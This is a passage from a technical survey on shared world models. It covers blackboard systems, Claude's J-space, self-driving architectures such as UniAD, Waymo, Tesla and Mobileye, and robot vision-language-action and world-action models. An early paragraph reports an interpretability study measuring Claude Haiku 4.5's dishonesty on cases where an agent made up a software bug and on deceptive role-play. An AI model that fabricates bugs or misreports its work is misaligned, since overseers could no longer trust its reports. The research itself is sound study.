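A workspace partly meets the requirement of one shared state. In Hearsay-II, every knowledge source could read the current guesses about a sentence. Most of the model's information, however, lies outside the J-space. In the household robot, such a workspace could hold "full mug" and "turning left", but the exact angle of the gripper would probably stay inside the arm module.

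A workspace also selects information, but that is different from choosing an action. Goyal and colleagues' network scores modules by how relevant their information is, not by how good an outcome would be. The workspace may select "the mug is full" without settling whether the robot should drive slowly or make two trips. Hearsay-II came closer to having a single way of choosing actions, because its scheduler ranked every waiting action on one scale. But those actions were all steps in processing speech, and they served the single goal of understanding the sentence.

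The main thing Hearsay-II lacked was a prediction of how its actions would affect the environment. It predicted which words could come next, but none of its actions affected what the speaker had said. Its scheduler did use a short description of how each waiting action would probably change the blackboard, which amounts to a very simple world model of the blackboard alone.

The J-space experiments give good evidence that Claude plans its own text, but they did not test whether the J-space predicts how an action would change an outside environment. Before Claude completed a rhyming couplet, the lens showed the rhyme "fight". When the researchers swapped it for "light", Claude also changed an earlier word from "coming" to "morning".

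There is more evidence on corrections that reach every function. On Hearsay-II's blackboard, a change to a word's rating also affected the phrases built from it, but the knowledge sources didn't learn from their mistakes while in use. To test whether training one function could change another, Gurnee and colleagues interrupted transcripts of Claude Haiku 4.5 at work, asked the model to reflect, and trained it only on reflections based on ethical principles.

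They then tested the model, without asking it to reflect, on reports about work in which an agent had made up a software bug. Training had lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they removed ethics-related directions that had become more active in the J-space, the score rose to 0.22. Removing the same directions from the original model did not change its score. On a second test, role-play with deceptive instructions, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the directions raised it only to 0.23. Shared content can therefore transfer what a model learns in one function to another, although the second result suggests that some of the transfer happens in other ways.

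Engineers could add the missing prediction by making a world model one of the specialists. If the driving module posted a plan to turn sharply, the world model could combine it with "full mug" and post a 0.3 chance of a spill. The arm could then steady the mug, or the driving module could turn more gently. But the modules would have to learn to act on the warning. The agents in Qian and colleagues' study often failed to benefit even from exact predictions already in their record.

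## Self-driving cars built in stages and as one network

Engineers have built self-driving cars as chains of separate modules, as single networks and as mixtures of the two, and companies now carry passengers in some of them. Driving is a narrower job than fetching tea, since the car only has to choose a path and a speed. But it must do so within a fraction of a second, and a mistake can kill someone. Engineers therefore give safety high priority when deciding what the parts of the system should share.

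### A half-hidden pedestrian in a chain of modules

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain. Sensors collect readings, and the car finds its position on a map. A perception module then lists nearby objects with their positions and speeds, and a prediction module forecasts where each will be over the next few seconds. A planning module picks a path, and a control module turns it into steering, throttle and braking.

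Suppose a woman is about to step out from behind a parked van. The car's camera captures her head and one shoulder. She is leaning forward and looking at her phone.

1. Perception draws a box around the visible part of her and labels it "pedestrian", with 60 percent confidence and a speed near zero.
2. Prediction receives a pedestrian who is standing still beside the road and forecasts that she will stay there.
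3. Planning finds that her predicted position is outside the lane and keeps the car at 50 kilometres an hour.
4. Control follows the plan exactly.

Suppose a modular self-driving car is about to hit a pedestrian even though every module did its job. The camera image showed her leaning, with a phone, and with her legs hidden from view, but the interface between detection and planning had no field for these details. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) says that object detection typically outputs only a box and a class label, and omits context that could improve later decisions. If the interface also dropped every detection below 70 percent confidence, and hers fell below that, the planner would not even receive the box.

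Engineers could add fields for posture and for how much of a person is hidden. But Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, argues in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that no list of variables is enough to drive well.

Passing messages between stages also takes time. *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning in Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which these delays cascaded through the whole system. If each of five stages adds 20 milliseconds, a car moving at 50 km/h travels another 1.4 metres before it reacts.

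The separate stages make the accident easy to investigate, because the object list shows that the detector found the woman and that the forecast was wrong.

### How training passes a planning error back

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD, a network whose stages have separate functions but learn together. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls UniAD a conceptual turning point. The network replaces boxes with *queries*, vectors that each gather information about one thing. There is a query for every tracked road user, every lane or crossing, and the car itself.

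UniAD first turns its camera images into a grid of features representing the scene from above. One stage tracks road users on this grid and another maps the road. A third uses the queries from both stages to forecast several possible paths for each road user, and a fourth predicts which parts of the grid will be occupied. The planner then combines the car's own query with a command such as "turn left" and uses the grid again to produce a path.

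Let L be the error in the planned path, q the woman's query and θ the parameters of the perception stage. Training can calculate how perception should change, along the route through this query, as

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂q × ∂q/∂θ.

The first factor measures how the planning error changes with the query, and the second measures how the query changes with perception's parameters. If the human driver in the recording slowed down and UniAD's plan did not, this calculation pushes perception to encode more of the cues that called for slowing down, such as the lean. A confidence threshold would block the correction, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves a yes-or-no output unchanged.

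Hu and colleagues trained perception alone for six passes through the data, then all stages together for 20. Each stage kept its own training target, so people could still read its output. They tested several versions on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The table gives the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's, and how often the planned path led to a collision.

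| Tasks in the network | Distance | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| All five tasks, with separate outputs from shared features | 1.15 m | 0.94% |
| Planning only | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| Tracking, mapping, path forecasts and planning, connected | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
| All five tasks, connected (UniAD) | 1.00 m | 0.43% |

The network that shared features but kept its outputs separate did worse than one that only planned. Perception and prediction became useful to the planner when they were connected to it, but not when they only shared its input.

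Joint training's share of the gain is less certain, because none of these versions trained the same connected stages separately. The last drop in collisions also depends partly on a hand-written step that pushes the finished path away from places UniAD predicts will be occupied. In another test, adding this step cut the collision rate from about 0.73 to 0.53 percent, averaged over one, two and three seconds, and moved the path slightly further from the human driver's.

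Hu and colleagues also describe a scene in which the tracker missed objects but the planned path was still reasonable. A planner that consults the grid directly may still respond to the woman if the tracker misses her, whereas the planner in the classical chain cannot.

### From recordings to closed-loop tests

All these tests were *open-loop*, meaning that the system plans from a recording and its plan has no effect on the car or the traffic. In a *closed-loop* test, the car carries out the plan, so a bad turn changes what its cameras capture next. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) pointed out that nobody had yet demonstrated UniAD in a closed loop.

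UniAD later did poorly on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the driving simulator CARLA. The benchmark's driving score multiplies the percentage of a route completed by a penalty for each offence, so a car that finishes but hits one pedestrian scores 50. In the published results collected in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), UniAD scored 45.8 and completed 16 percent of routes without an offence. The best system in the collection, SparseDriveV2, scored 89.2 and completed 70 percent of them without an offence.

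In a comparison of seven systems, UniAD's paths were the closest to the human driver's, but its driving score was the second lowest. Its low error on recordings was therefore weak evidence of good driving. These results don't count against joint training, because SparseDriveV2 is also an end-to-end system. Bench2Drive has its own flaws, which *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes.

One reason for the gap is that small errors build up. *AutoE2E* (2026), a paper on a driving network for the open-source Autoware project, reports one such failure. The network had learned to rely on the car's recent rate of turning. In recordings, that history always came from a competent driver, but in a closed loop it included the network's own mistakes, and the car drifted 5 to 10 degrees off its lane. When the developers replayed the drive with this history set to zero, the plan stayed within about 2 degrees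 of straight.

Developers can sometimes correct such a fault without retraining perception. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapted the network from openpilot, a driver-assistance system that could follow a lane and the car ahead but could not turn at intersections. The adaptation froze the vision part and trained only 5 percent of the parameters, using simulated drives. The paper reports that the resulting system is competitive with other end-to-end systems.

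*Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (Atasever, Reina Corona et al., 2025) compares joint designs with separate modules by running eight systems in the same simulator. The driving scores of five of them follow.

| System | Input | Whole routes | Single traffic scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++, end-to-end | Camera and lidar | 54 | 56 |
| TCP, end-to-end | Camera | 22 | 15 |
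| PlanT 2.0, learned planner | True list of objects and roads | 75 | 53 |
| PDM-Lite, hand-written rules | True list of objects and roads | 72 | 53 |
| Motion Transformer with a separate controller | Map and road users' past movements | 20 | 30 |

Results vary more within each kind of design than between them. The comparison is also unfair, because PlanT 2.0 and PDM-Lite received a perfect object list from the simulator, which no real perception module could supply. The Motion Transformer had learned from real traffic and may have done badly because the simulated traffic was unfamiliar.

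Still, two planners given only information about objects and roads scored above 70 on whole routes. A correct object list can therefore support competent driving, at least in a simulator where few pedestrians reveal their intentions by leaning.

### Parts that must all fail

The most precise argument against end-to-end training is that it can need exponentially more examples than training parts with a clear meaning, such as a vehicle detector. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua showed this for some cases in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016). Both men lead Mobileye, which sells driving systems built from such parts, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

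Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua start from the difficulty of testing. If a system is allowed to fail in at most a fraction ε of situations but its true failure rate is 2ε, testers should expect one failure in 1/(2ε) examples. With far fewer examples, they cannot distinguish the two rates. For an ε of one in a billion, they would need about 500 million examples, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect training to need several orders of magnitude more.

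They then construct a system in which an accident requires several things to go wrong at once. For example, the car hits another vehicle only if the camera misses it, the radar misses it and it is in a dangerous position. If there are T such events with probabilities p₁ to p_T, then

P(accident) ≤ cᵀ × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T.

The number c allows for some dependence between the events. Once the earlier ones have happened, the next may be at most c times as likely as usual. With c = 1.1 and three one-in-a-million events, the limit is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

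Engineers can test each part separately, against a much higher failure rate than the whole system is allowed. If a single network handles a million examples without a failure, its failure rate is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ with 95 percent confidence, by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's formula. If three parts each pass the same million examples, the upper limit on the rate at which all three fail together is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

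"Exponentially" here describes growth with the number of parts. If each part fails independently once in 1,000 cases, a few thousand examples are enough to measure its failure rate. But three parts fail together once in a billion cases, and four once in a trillion. Testers who can observe only the whole system have to wait for these joint failures.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's system fails only if every part fails, whereas each stage added to a chain makes failure more likely. Their argument therefore supports using parts that back each other up, but gives little support to a chain in which perception, prediction and planning each happen once.

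### What the argument assumes

The half-hidden pedestrian is a hard case for the assumption about dependence. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua reason that a vehicle in a dangerous position is close, and so easier to detect than most. But the woman is in danger because the van hides her, which also makes her harder to detect.

The van may also block both sensors. Suppose the camera and the radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses were independent, both sensors would miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. If a tenth of each sensor's misses come from obstacles that block both, both miss at least one pedestrian in 10,000. That is at least 100 times the independent rate, so c is at least 100.

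A test with a million examples would reveal this, because it would contain about 100 joint misses. But if each sensor missed only one pedestrian in a million, the same test would contain about one miss per sensor, far too few to measure c. Engineers would have to justify their value for c from what they know about the sensors.

The proof for the whole car also includes a remainder, which covers accidents that happen even though every part worked. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that it is close to zero and give the example of a tyre that suddenly explodes. But if the detector found the woman and the car hit her because no part was responsible for posture, her accident belongs in the remainder too. So does any other accident caused by something the interfaces leave out, and testing the parts will not measure these accidents.

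### What larger fleets change

The companies that favour end-to-end training now have far more driving data than anyone had in 2016. In *Autonomous decisions*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) restate their case as a trade-off between two kinds of error, *bias* and *variance*. A system that represents the road as a list of objects has bias because the list cannot represent everything that matters, and more data does not remove this error. A single network has less bias but more variance, meaning that it fits its training examples and may fail on new ones, though more data does reduce this error.

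Their example is a fleet of a million cars that each drive an hour a day, with a target of one critical failure in 10 million hours. Demonstrating this with 95 percent confidence takes about 30 million hours without a failure, which the fleet drives in a month. A very large fleet could therefore do the amount of testing that looked prohibitive in 2016. But the count of hours restarts whenever engineers change the network.

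Finding and fixing the remaining failures may take longer. Suppose a network still fails in 1,000 rare situations, each of which occurs once in a billion hours. It then fails once in a million hours, and engineers must fix about 900 of the situations to reach the target. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate that this would take around three years, because the fleet encounters one of them a day.

That estimate is too optimistic, even on their own assumptions. As engineers fix situations, the fleet meets the remaining ones less often, so fixing 900 would take about 2,300 days, more than six years. A fleet ten times as large would need about 230 days. The time needed depends on how the rare failures are distributed, which Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz acknowledge no one knows.

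One proposal combines the two approaches by giving an end-to-end network a second output that lists the objects around the car. An unusual farm vehicle appears beside the road much more often than directly ahead. A network that learns only from the driver's steering and braking gains little from seeing the vehicle beside the road, because the driver does not react to it. If the network must also list the vehicle, the same scene becomes a useful training example. UniAD's tracking stage had this kind of training target.

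### What the companies say they run

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, described its current design in December 2025 in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. A fast encoder combines camera, lidar and radar readings, while a slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, this model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route.

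Both feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. Waymo passes embeddings between these components, along with a compact list of objects, their attributes and the road layout. The embeddings carry rich detail and let errors propagate back through the whole network in training. Other software can use the list to check the result. A separate validation layer checks every path before the car follows it.

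Dolgov told Understanding AI that the reason for the fast encoder is that milliseconds matter when an object appears from behind a parked car, a situation much like the example of the woman and the van. The system also learns the format of each object's vector. Understanding AI suspects that this format resembles the one in an earlier Waymo research system, where a pedestrian's vector might record the position of her head, arms and legs. If so, the planner could receive information about the woman's lean without an engineer having thought to include it.

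Tesla went further with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, it replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network that turns camera images into driving commands. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, explained the change in a talk reported by Understanding AI. He said Tesla had used explicit modules because they were much easier to debug, but had found it very hard to write human values into code.

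For example, the car could give the woman more room by briefly crossing the centre line. A programmer would have to decide in advance how much risk from oncoming traffic to accept for a given amount of extra room, whereas a network can learn this from how people drive. But people also roll through stop signs. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz point out that Tesla had to remove such examples from its training data, so some of the rules moved from the driving program to the program that selects the data.

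Mobileye keeps the stages more separate. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate models for sensing, planning and acting, which the company's engineers develop independently. The system uses cameras, radar, lidar and different AI methods to perceive the road in several independent ways. Fixed safety rules, which the system does not have to learn, limit what the car may do.

General Motors uses the same name for a different design. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes shared encoders that feed both a perception component, whose output people can read, and a component that generates paths. Errors in the paths train the shared encoders, as in UniAD. Guardrails then check each path against physics, drivable space and safety margins.

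These designs are more alike than one would expect from their labels. Waymo, General Motors and Tesla all use end-to-end training, and Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out in the same Understanding AI article that such training does not rule out modules. The companies disagree about how many readable outputs and separate checks to add to the trained system.

### Claims and outside evidence

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) argued for fewer, larger models but against a single network that turns pixels directly into steering commands. Its main objection is that people cannot tell how such a network reaches a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that "just pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar".

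Waymo's post gives no test results for the systems it says fell short, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Axios also notes that the industry-wide standards Waymo wants favour Waymo because of its long head start, and that its experience makes its argument more credible but does not settle the debate.

Waymo's large safety record doesn't isolate the effect of its architecture. The company says its cars had driven 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, and estimates that at least 841 people avoided injuries as a result. The cars' lidar, radar and detailed maps could each account for part of that result. Tesla's service in Austin began with a safety driver in the passenger seat and remote staff who could intervene, so the strong early results that Nebot and Berrio Perez report don't measure the network alone.

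Even Waymo's record is short by the standards of safety engineering. Sifakis (2026) argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that safety-critical tasks require a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is out of reach for current AI components. Waymo's 270 million miles amount to 13.5 million hours at an average of 20 miles an hour. Demonstrating Sifakis's rate with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 million hours without a failure, more than 20 times as long.

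Sifakis, who is not a carmaker, sees a gradual shift from single networks towards modular designs. Academic results do not yet clearly favour either side. According to *The Role of World Models in Shaping Autonomous Driving* (2025), designs that unify prediction, planning and scene understanding have not shown a significant advantage over traditional methods.

### Why two world models can be safer than one

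Testing a whole car to such a standard is so slow that engineers have a reason to keep two models of the road separate. Suppose two independent models each miss a pedestrian in one of every 10,000 encounters like the one with the van. Testers can establish this rate with 95 percent confidence from about 30,000 encounters per model without a miss. If the car brakes whenever either model detects the pedestrian, it will fail to brake only when both miss her, which happens once in 100 million encounters. Testing a single model to that failure rate would take 300 million encounters.

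The figure holds only if the two models' misses are independent, but partial independence still helps. If each model also misses 1 percent of what the other misses, both miss once in a million encounters. That rate is a hundred times higher than with full independence, but still a hundred times lower than with one model.

Two models also produce more false alarms than one. If each triggers needless braking once in 1,000 hours, the car brakes needlessly about once in 500 hours, and a car that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind. Engineers could require both models to agree before the car brakes hard, but they would then lose much of the second model's protection against missed hazards.

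A check adds little if it depends on the same perception as the plan. In General Motors' design, the guardrails can use objects from the perception component, which shares its encoders with the path generator. If those encoders miss the woman, the generator plans a path through her and the guardrails may find nothing in the way. Waymo describes its validation layer as independent, but its world decoder also supplies signals for validation. It does not specify in either post how much the layer can detect on its own.

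Waymo's training has a similar weak point because the company adapts one foundation model into the driver, a simulator that trains and tests it, and a critic that looks for bad driving. If that model underestimated how often people step out from behind vans, the simulator might rarely produce such scenes, and the critic might not flag the driver for passing vans too fast. Waymo warns that a driver without a good critic risks "grading its own homework". Real driving and rider complaints provide an outside check, but only after the car has encountered the situation.

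Knowledge from another source can also help. Waymo has built a generative world model for simulation on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a very large and diverse set of videos. Waymo's model can produce camera and lidar data for events its fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado. Engineers can also change the car's actions in a recorded event and simulate what would have happened. Waymo presents the model as a testing tool, not as the car's planner.

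The Autoware project has also decided against a single model. *AutoE2E* describes a plan for three separate parts: one that reacts, one that reasons and one that predicts the results of actions. The developers do not intend to train them as one network.

### Which requirements the designs meet

All these cars have one action space, but only because it is small. The table compares the designs on the other four requirements for a central world model.

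| Design | Shared state | Prediction of consequences | Choice between actions | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chain | Object list and map | Other road users only | One planner | Engineers correct each module separately |
| UniAD | Features and queries | Other road users only | One planner and a collision step | Joint training adjusts every stage |
| Tesla | Inside one network | Not demonstrated | One network | Joint training adjusts the whole network |
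| Waymo | Embeddings and objects | Other road users in the car, effects of its own actions in simulation | Path generator, with a check that can reject its paths | Joint training, followed by safety tests |
| General Motors | Shared encoders | World models are an optional aid in training | Path generator with guardrails | Joint training through the shared encoders |
| Mobileye | Several independent estimates | Not specified | Planner with fixed safety rules | Engineers develop each layer separately |

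Prediction is the least complete part of UniAD. *The Role of World Models in Shaping Autonomous Driving* notes that UniAD's forecasts cover only traffic participants. UniAD also makes them before the final plan, so it can't compare what the woman would do if the car braked with what she would do if it sounded its horn. Other systems predict and plan several times at each step, which improves the plans but, according to the same survey, severely slows the car's software.

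A planner weighs a late arrival against an uncomfortable turn, but a safety check rejects a path that risks a collision, however much time it would save. Sifakis makes the related point that world models can predict what might happen but cannot determine what the car should do.

Mobileye deliberately does without a single shared state, because its independent estimates protect the car only if one error cannot spread to all of them. This separation also keeps corrections from spreading, so if engineers find that the camera model misjudges people beside vans, they have to check whether the radar and lidar models share the fault and fix each faulty model separately. In a jointly trained network, one round of training could correct every stage, but the engineers would have to test the whole car again.

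## Robots run by vision, language and action models

In this section's example, a robot is asked to clear a table that holds two plates and a half-full mug of tea, and the dishwasher is in the next room. The robot has more to coordinate than a self-driving car, because it has to recognise what belongs in the dishwasher, move two arms and a set of wheels, and keep the mug upright. Many engineers now give such jobs to a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Others use a *world-action model* (WAM), which *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines as a model that couples predicting future states with generating actions.

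### Movements written as tokens

DeepMind's Gato (2022) was a single network with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 604 tasks. It played Atari games, captioned pictures, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. Its developers turned all of its data into tokens. They split text into pieces of words and images into small patches, and assigned each continuous number, such as a joint position, to one of 1,024 intervals. Gato learned to predict the next token, as a language model does, and a program turned its action tokens back into movements. Clearing the table would be one long sequence of alternating pictures and joint movements.

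Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of its tasks. But it matched or beat the average human on only 23 Atari games, while a version trained on Atari alone did so on 44. Sharing one small network among so many tasks therefore weakened its performance on Atari. The developers had kept the network small so that it could control a robot in real time.

Google DeepMind built RT-2 (2023) by taking a large vision-language model, already trained on web images and text, and training it further on a mixture of web data and robot recordings. RT-2 wrote each action as eight whole numbers: one for whether to stop, three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its rotation, and one for how far it should open. The last seven each ranged from 0 to 255. If the gripper could move up to 10 centimetres either way in one action, its position would be set in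 steps of about 0.8 millimetres, which is fine enough to handle a plate.

The web data helped RT-2 handle things that appeared in no robot recording. For example, it could move a can to a picture of Taylor Swift. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded about 62 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for its predecessor, RT-1. But it learned no new movements from the web, so it might recognise a dishwasher without being able to open one. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, produced only one to three actions per second. An arm moving at 30 centimetres a second would travel at least 10 centimetres between actions, too far to correct a tilting mug in time.

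### A slow part and a fast part

Later designs use a large model for recognition and language and a smaller one for movement. This division resembles that of the three-layer robots of the 1990s, except that both parts are trained networks.

The company Physical Intelligence built π0 (2024) from a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters and an "action expert" with 300 million. The action expert produces a *chunk* of 50 actions at once, starting from random numbers and refining them in ten passes. On a robot that carries out 50 actions per second, a chunk covers one second, and π0 computes a new chunk every half second.

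Its successor, π0.5 (2025), writes out a subtask before it acts. Given "clear the table", it might write "pick up the plate", and the action expert then produces movements for that subtask. Physical Intelligence tested it in homes that were not in its training data. The full system did best, followed by a version that was trained to write subtasks but did not write them when controlling the robot. Much of the benefit of planning in words therefore came from the training.

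In Nvidia's GR00T N1 (2025), a model for humanoid robots, a vision-language model passes embeddings instead of words to an action model. The vision-language model runs 10 times a second and the action model 120 times, so about 12 actions depend on each set of embeddings. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025) separates the parts the most. A planning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, can search the web, divide the task into steps and check whether each step worked. It sends each step as a sentence to a vision-language-action (VLA) model as the task progresses, rather than at fixed intervals. The VLA can generate short notes for its own use before it moves the robot.

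When a planner sends a vision-language-action (VLA) model its instructions as a sentence, people can read them and engineers can replace the planner without retraining the VLA, but the sentence may omit details such as how full a mug is. An embedding can carry such details, but it couples the planner and the VLA more tightly.

The slow part's output can also go out of date. *Physical AI* points out that the body and the environment keep changing while a robot computes, so a target that was right may be wrong by the time the robot acts. Suppose the owner picks up the mug as the robot reaches for it, moving it at half a metre per second. In GR00T N1, images reach the action model only through the vision-language model, so the mug can move 5 centimetres before new embeddings arrive. With π0's half-second interval, it can move 25 centimetres. An outdated written instruction can cause errors for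 longer. The fast part may have a current picture of the empty table, but it is still instructed to pick up the mug and may reach for something else until the planner writes a new subtask.

Robots can also keep moving while they compute. *OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that starts computing the next chunk of actions before the robot finishes the current one. Suppose each chunk has 32 actions, of which the robot carries out 16. When eight remain, the server takes a new picture and starts computing. The robot finishes those eight, skips the first eight of the new chunk, which cover the same moments, and carries out the next 16. At 50 actions per second, the picture behind the new chunk is 0.16 seconds old when the robot starts on it and 0.48 seconds old when it finishes. However, Wang and colleagues let the robot pause for each new chunk in all the benchmark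 tests of their finished model, so those results don't show how well the model works when its plans are outdated.

### Predicting pictures together with movements

Lu, Zhai and colleagues describe most VLAs as primarily reactive, because their training does not model how a different action would change what happens next. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, one argument for WAMs is that a VLA learns about objects from images and text but learns physics only from robot actions. A WAM starts from a video generator, which has already learned how scenes change. When asked to clear the table, it might predict a short clip of its gripper lifting a plate, along with the movements needed to lift it.

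Engineers have built WAMs in two main ways:

- In a single-backbone design, one network processes video and actions as one sequence. DreamZero, with 14 billion parameters, is an example.
- In a two-part design, a smaller action network reads the internal activity of a video network. Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA are examples.

Either design can generate pictures and movements together, or generate the pictures first, then infer the movements that would produce them. Systems also differ in when they predict. According to *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026), DreamZero and LingBot-VA generate future video while controlling the robot, whereas Fast-WAM predicts video only in training.

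It is not obvious that any of this should improve control. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) asks whether a WAM gains any ability over a direct policy if both learn only from the same demonstrations. Let o be the current observation, l the instruction, v a future video and a the actions. A WAM that generates the video first chooses actions with probability

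p(a|o, l) = Σ p(v|o, l) × p(a|o, l, v),

where the sum runs over possible videos. The left-hand side is what a VLA learns directly. Suppose people in the recordings took a plate first 70 percent of the time and the mug first 30 percent. A perfect VLA would take a plate first 70 percent of the time. A perfect WAM would predict a plate-first video 70 percent of the time, then produce the matching movements, so the two robots would behave identically. Any advantage must come from how well real networks learn, for example because video gives them more to learn from.

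The factor p(v|o, l) predicts what a demonstrator would probably do next, whatever action the robot is considering, so it is not a world model of the kind used in planning.

### Seven ways to couple video and action

WAMs usually differ in their video networks, training data and couplings all at once, so comparing their scores doesn't show which difference matters. Wang and colleagues therefore built OpenWAM from interchangeable parts. To compare couplings, they trained every version with the same video generator, the 5-billion-parameter Wan2.2, on the same 27,500 demonstrations of RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of more than 50 simulated two-arm tasks.

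| Coupling | Success |
|---|---|
| One network for video and actions | 85.5% |
| One network, with some layers reserved for actions | 84.6% |
| Two networks, joined by shared attention | 92.4% |
| Two networks, actions read video, action errors also train the video network | 88.3% |
| The same, but action errors do not reach the video network | 91.9% |
| Two networks, video first and then actions | 88.0% |
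| Three networks, including a vision-language model | 92.6% |

The best two-part design beat the single network by about 7 points. Some of that gain may come from the action network's extra parameters, although reserving layers for actions within the single network did not help. Adding a vision-language model made almost no difference on these tasks.

Two rows of the table are relevant to end-to-end training. When the action network took input from the video network through a one-way connection, success was almost 4 points higher if action errors did not adjust the video network. Training on actions may have damaged what that network had learned from video. But in the best two-part design, action errors did adjust the video network, so the effect depends on how the parts are joined.

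Wang and colleagues then kept the shared-attention design and changed only which part, video or action, could use information from the other. The success rate was about 87 percent when neither could, 88 percent when only the video part could, and 92 percent when only the action part could. Letting both do so added nothing at first, but worked better after the model had trained on a broader collection of human and robot recordings.

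These differences are not much larger than those between two laboratories' versions of one design. In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) used the same video generator to build a model that also generates video first and then actions. Their model scored 91.3 percent on the same benchmark, about 3 points more than OpenWAM's version.

*OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a separate Stanford project with the same name, compared four orders of generation on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks for one arm. Average success was 98.6 percent with video first, 96.8 percent with actions first, 97.6 percent with both together and 98.0 percent when each was predicted without access to the other. The benchmark may be too easy to separate them. The video network's earlier training mattered far more. With the video-first design, success on LIBERO's long tasks rose from 68.4 to 97.8 percent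 after the researchers trained the network on robot and human videos and adapted it to predict forward in time.

### Whether predicting the future improves control

The fairest test of video prediction removes it and keeps everything else the same. Yuan and colleagues tested removing it during action and removing it from training. Fast-WAM, which learns to predict video but skips the prediction when it acts, scored 91.8 percent on RoboTwin. Versions that also generated video while acting scored 90.6 and 91.3 percent. A version with the same network but no video prediction in training scored 83.8 percent and folded a real towel in only 10 percent of attempts. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the main value of prediction may lie in training. Skipping it during action also reduced computing time per chunk to 190 milliseconds, from 810 in the video-first version.

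An extra training task might help even if it doesn't involve predicting the future. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* by training Fast-WAM's network to predict the features of a frame instead of generating video. They used LIBERO-Plus, which alters the cameras, lighting, layout and other conditions of the LIBERO tasks.

| Extra training task | Success on altered scenes |
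|---|---|
| None | 45.6% |
| Generate the future video | 55.3% |
| Predict features of the current frame | 44.6% |
| Predict features of future frames | 55.6% |

The 10-point gain therefore came from the future content, and the network did not have to generate pictures to achieve it. Success rose to 64.5 percent when the target was a simpler set of features. This method needed an estimated 73 percent less computation per training example than video generation, so extra computation can't explain the gain. The starting network did not have to be a video generator either, since a policy built on a vision-language model and trained to predict future features reached 81.1 percent. In a second architecture, ImageWAM, predicting current features raised success from 61.4 to 69.7 percent, while predicting future features instead raised it to 80.0 percent.

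Yuan and colleagues' other conclusion, that robots don't need to predict the future while they act, has held up less well. They tested their models on the kinds of scenes used in training. In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) used Fast-WAM's architecture and the same training budget to compare versions with and without access to a predicted future during action.

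| Test | Predicts during action | Predicts only in training |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar LIBERO tasks | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Altered scenes (LIBERO-Plus) | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| New tasks | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| New tasks, after watching videos of them | 69.9% | 5.9% |

The videos in the last row contained no record of the robot's movements, so the researchers could train only the video part on them. The version that predicts during action could turn what it learned from them into movements, but the other version almost never could. If this holds outside simulation, an owner could teach a robot to load an unfamiliar dishwasher by showing it a video.

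Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *iWAM*, found an even larger gap using a big, varied collection of real robot recordings. On three simulated tasks in unfamiliar settings, the version that generated a future succeeded in 96.7 percent of attempts, and the Fast-WAM version in 9.2 percent. On three tasks with real robots, the first succeeded in 48 of 60 attempts (80 percent) and the Fast-WAM version in 8 of 60 (13 percent). The Fast-WAM version sometimes handled objects unrelated to the instruction. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) reports that in such designs the action part makes only weak use of what the video part has learned about the future, which may explain these failures.

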